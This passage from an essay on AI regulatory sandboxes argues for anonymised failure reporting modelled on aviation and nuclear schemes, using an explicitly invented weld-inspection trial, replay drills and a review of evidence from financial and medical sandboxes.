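In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood a clearance to land, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, though this doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

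AI developers have similar reasons to keep quiet. CIPL's *Learning from Practice* (2025), a think tank's comparison of sandboxes, lists fear of enforcement, bad publicity and the loss of commercial secrets among firms' reasons for staying out. It recommends both protecting firms' sensitive information and publishing reports on what happened. The two are compatible, since a developer of weld models can keep its training method secret while telling other plants that a change of scanner setting made its models miss defects. Norway's data protection authority already publishes a detailed report on each of its sandbox projects.

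A regulator could therefore split each failure record in two. Other operators would see what set off the failure, how people noticed it and what they tried. The regulator, or a third party like NASA, would keep the model's details confidential. Removing the developer's name does little to hide its identity if only one company sells weld models, so some embarrassment is unavoidable. The developer might be justified in asking to check the wording, but not in delaying a warning to plants that use the same models.

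People choose what to report to the aviation scheme, so the number of reports can't show how often something happens, and an AI scheme would have the same limitation. The number may rise because flying has become more dangerous or because pilots have become more willing to report.

### Systems that change every few months

The biggest difference from nuclear power and aviation is how quickly AI systems are replaced. A lesson about a reactor valve can stay useful for decades, but a supplier may replace a model before anyone publishes a report on it. The MHRA's AI Airlock, for example, held its second-phase workshops in February 2026 and published the results in June. A developer that updates its model every three months would have released a new version by then.

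Many failures have little to do with the particular model. Radiographers who trust one machine too much, for example, will probably overtrust its replacement. Testers should therefore record what each lesson depends on. Lessons about alarms, staffing and equipment hold until those change, but lessons about a model expire when the supplier replaces it, and testers should then rerun the old failure on the new version.

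If somebody has saved the model, the software and the inputs, testers can repeat the original AI failure as often as they like, which they can't do with a reactor accident. But a faulty update can reach every customer on the same day, so a monthly bulletin would be too slow. The developer should send a short alert at once and the full record later.

### A failure record for weld inspection

The record below describes an invented trial of the weld system. Its six standard fields are the configuration, the trigger, the first visible sign, the time to detection, the attempted recovery and the residual harm. The last two rows help the plant use the record later.

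| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Both models locked at version 3.2. Radiographers read every film flagged as actionable and 10% of the rest. The plant processes 200 films a day, including four seeded defects |
| Trigger | Day 1: testers lowered the scanner's contrast without telling the radiographers |
| First visible sign | Day 1: the share of films that the models cleared rose from 95% to 97%, on a chart that nobody had the job of checking |
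| Time to detection | Day 4: the running score on seeded defects set off the alarm, after 6 misses in 16 |
| Attempted recovery | Day 4: the supervisor suspected mislabelled test welds and restarted the software, which changed nothing. Day 5: radiographers resumed reading every film and re-read those from day 4 |
| Residual harm | About 520 cleared films from days 1 to 3 that nobody had read. In real use, any defects on them would have gone into service |
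| Lessons | Until version 3.2 is replaced: the models do badly at low contrast. Lasting: check the share of cleared films daily, and start re-reading from when the score was last at zero |
| Later check | In six months, change a different scanner setting without notice. Staff pass if they identify the first affected film within a day of the alarm |

The supervisor's wrong guess belongs in the record, although a polished report would probably leave it out. Someone facing the same alarm is quite likely to make the same guess, and needs to know how much time it wasted. The record also shows that the alarm worked but the recovery didn't. The radiographers could have seen from the chart that the trouble began on day 1, but they went back only to the day of the alarm.

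The plant could also write a rule based on the failure. After any change to the scanner, staff would X-ray ten test welds with known defects and stop using the AI if it missed three or more. If the true miss rate had risen to 40%, this check would catch the problem about 83% of the time, within hours instead of days. At the normal miss rate of 10%, staff would stop using the AI unnecessarily after about 7% of checks. That false alarm rate seems acceptable if the scanner is changed only a few times a year.

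### Replays and drills

New staff can go through the recorded failure as if it were happening to them:

1. The trainer restores the saved software and films, and shows trainees only what the original staff could see at each point.
2. Before each decision, the trainer pauses and has each trainee write down what they think is wrong and what they would do.
3. The trainer then shows what the original staff did and what followed.
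4. On another day, trainees face a similar alarm with a different cause and some of the information missing.

Writing the answers down matters because people who know an outcome tend to think they would have predicted it. Varying the cause between drills matters just as much, because if every drill ends with somebody finding a bad scanner setting, trainees will learn to blame the scanner. In some drills, the test welds should in fact be mislabelled, so that the supervisor's guess is right.

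The missing information should resemble what goes missing in practice. The trainer might withhold one day's logs, make the scanner technician unavailable, or have two instruments disagree, as they seemed to at Three Mile Island. Inspectors from the regulator should also take part, because they need to practise deciding whether to stop a trial when the developer's explanation is plausible but nobody yet knows whether it's true. In June 2026, OpenAI staff faced that kind of decision about an alert and let the test continue.

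The later check should measure what people do, because a signature on a training form shows only that they attended. A plant with several shifts could have half of them replay the failure and the other half read the report, then give them all the same surprise drill. If the shifts that replayed the failure don't find the first affected film any sooner than the others, the plant should change the training or drop it. A regulator can check its own learning by seeing whether the failure changed what it asked of the next applicant.

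### What the evidence on sandboxes measures

Most studies of existing sandboxes have not measured whether regulators learn from them. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, the best-known study, examined the UK's sandbox for financial technology firms. It found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering than firms that didn't enter, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. A later version also looked at patents and firm survival.

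These results are useful to a firm deciding whether to apply, but they don't show whether the regulator became better at its job. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, makes this objection to the whole literature, including the FCA's 2017 review of its own sandbox. Of the four successes the FCA claimed, three mainly benefited the firms: faster launches, easier access to finance and more products tested. The fourth, that FCA staff had helped firms build in consumer protection, is closer to what a safety regulator wants. But Allen points out that the FCA based this claim partly on having designed safeguards with firms, which doesn't show that the safeguards worked.

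The researchers thought that firms raised extra capital because the sandbox gave investors better information and reduced uncertainty about regulation. But, as Allen notes, they couldn't rule out that investors may also have treated admission as a "stamp of approval". That would be worrying for an AI system in a dangerous setting, where a buyer might take admission as a sign of safety before any tests had finished. A regulator can reduce the risk by banning firms from using its name in advertising and by publishing each firm's failures under the firm's name. Researchers could also check whether the money arrives when a firm is admitted or when its results come out.

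Surveys come closer to measuring learning, but they rely on regulators' own accounts. *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion?*, by the financial inclusion group CGAP, reports a survey CGAP ran with the World Bank. Half of the 28 regulators that replied said they had changed rules in connection with sandbox tests or similar schemes. CGAP then looked at public information on nearly 100 firms in 12 sandboxes and found little evidence of formal rule changes. Both findings could be accurate, since regulators may have reinterpreted existing rules without rewriting them, and the survey question also covered other schemes. But the difference is a good reason to ask a regulator which rule it changed and what it saw that persuaded it.

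According to Allen, Sarro found that Canadian securities regulators kept using the sandbox's special arrangements for cryptocurrency trading platforms long after the firms had officially left. The regulators also tended to act on a risk only if it resembled a familiar one, or after it had harmed consumers badly enough to attract public attention. This falls short of the ideal Sarro describes in *Sandbox Fictions* (2025), in which a trial leaves the regulator better placed to decide how its rules should change. The evidence comes from one industry in one country, but it shows the pattern that failure testing is supposed to prevent.

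Spain's AI sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and Marcelin credits that experience with helping the Spanish authority publish guidelines on the AI Act in December. Publication alone doesn't show which parts of the guidelines came from watching a system run.

The AI Airlock has the fullest evaluation. The research agency Woodnewton interviewed and surveyed participants in the second phase and observed some sessions. The MHRA reports that participants were very satisfied and that the evaluation found clear signs of learning among MHRA staff. Participants' most consistent complaint was that the programme had not yet led to clearer guidance or policy changes. Some also found the workshops too theoretical, or thought that the people who knew the regulations best dominated them.

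The MHRA's report makes 31 recommendations, including guidance on when a medical AI may be updated and how to restore the earlier version. According to the MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025), findings from the pilot were also going to a national commission that advises the agency on new rules. The Airlock has produced records and, apparently, more experienced staff, but the rules had not yet changed when the report came out. That isn't surprising after two years, and the programme now has funding for three more.

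A regulator could measure its staff's learning more directly. Before a trial, officials would write down which failures they expect and how long people will take to notice them. Afterwards, they and colleagues who had only read the report would make the same kinds of predictions about a new system. If the officials who watched the trial predict no better than those colleagues, the trial may still have produced useful records, but it hasn't given the officials much experience.

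### Who volunteers

Firms choose whether to enter a sandbox, so those that enter aren't typical. Allen points out that regulators learn nothing from sandboxes about firms that designed their products to comply from the start, or about firms that claim the rules don't apply to them. The second group may well include the firms a safety regulator most needs to see. In the AI Airlock's second phase, 76% of applications came from micro and small enterprises, and only 14% concerned products already on the market.

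The regulator then selects from the applicants. The Airlock accepted four of 36 applicants in its pilot, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026), and seven of 51 in the second phase. Choosing systems that raise different questions is sensible, but it makes the group even less typical.

Relying on volunteers matters less for finding failures than for estimating how common they are. If one volunteer's weld-inspection models miss cracks at low contrast, a regulator has good reason to test everyone else's at low contrast too. But it can't conclude that most developers have the problem, or that developers who didn't volunteer don't. To learn about the others, it needs mandatory incident reports and inspections of systems already in use. INPO avoided this problem because every company running a US nuclear plant joined.

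### Staying independent with few experts

Supervising a trial brings officials close to the firm they are watching. Allen worries about *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to put an industry's interests ahead of the public's. Even without corruption, officials who get most of their information from developers may start to see problems as developers do, especially if the technology is hard to understand. An official may also become a "cheerleader" for a firm whose success would reflect well on the sandbox.

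Officials would learn much less if they were kept at a distance, so it makes more sense to divide the work. The people who help a firm through a trial shouldn't decide whether it passes, and an outside tester should choose some of the tests. Watching failures may also offer some protection, because officials who have seen the models approve a cracked weld have evidence beyond a sales presentation. But they need enough technical knowledge to judge whether the developer's explanation makes sense.

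People with that knowledge are scarce. Allen cites a 2019 report for the United Nations in which almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had seriously underestimated the resources a sandbox would need. The same report found that regulators could answer most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without live testing. The UK's data protection regulator, for instance, has an advice service that answers innovators' questions within 15 working days. CIPL recommends saving sandboxes for new and important problems. A regulator with three AI engineers should answer legal questions by letter and have the engineers watch systems run.

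### Sharing experience across borders

Small countries may not have even three. Longo, Bagni and Seferi (2025), in *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes’ ecosystem*, suggest joint sandboxes, in which EU countries could share staff and equipment. This would also make it harder for firms to shop around for the most lenient authority. Longo and colleagues acknowledge that there are few examples to copy, particularly for AI.

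In 2020, an international network of financial regulators invited firms to test products in several countries at once, but the results were disappointing. Each firm had to meet every country's entry criteria. Allen reports that 38 firms applied, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. The network hasn't run a second round. Allen also suspects that regulators who want their own firms to succeed may be reluctant to tell each other what went wrong.

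Sharing failure records should be easier than sharing trials, because countries can agree on what happened without agreeing on what the law should require. One regulator might tolerate a 10% miss rate for weld defects and another might not, but both can use the fact that misses rose to 6 in 16 after a change of contrast. They do need to count misses in the same way. If one country counts missed defects that are too small to matter and another doesn't, comparing their records will mislead both. Nuclear operators work under different national laws, but they have exchanged reports internationally on a large scale since 1989, when they set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators in response to Chernobyl. AI regulators could start with the six standard fields and an agreement to send each record automatically, so that no official has to decide whether to share a record that would embarrass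 a local firm.
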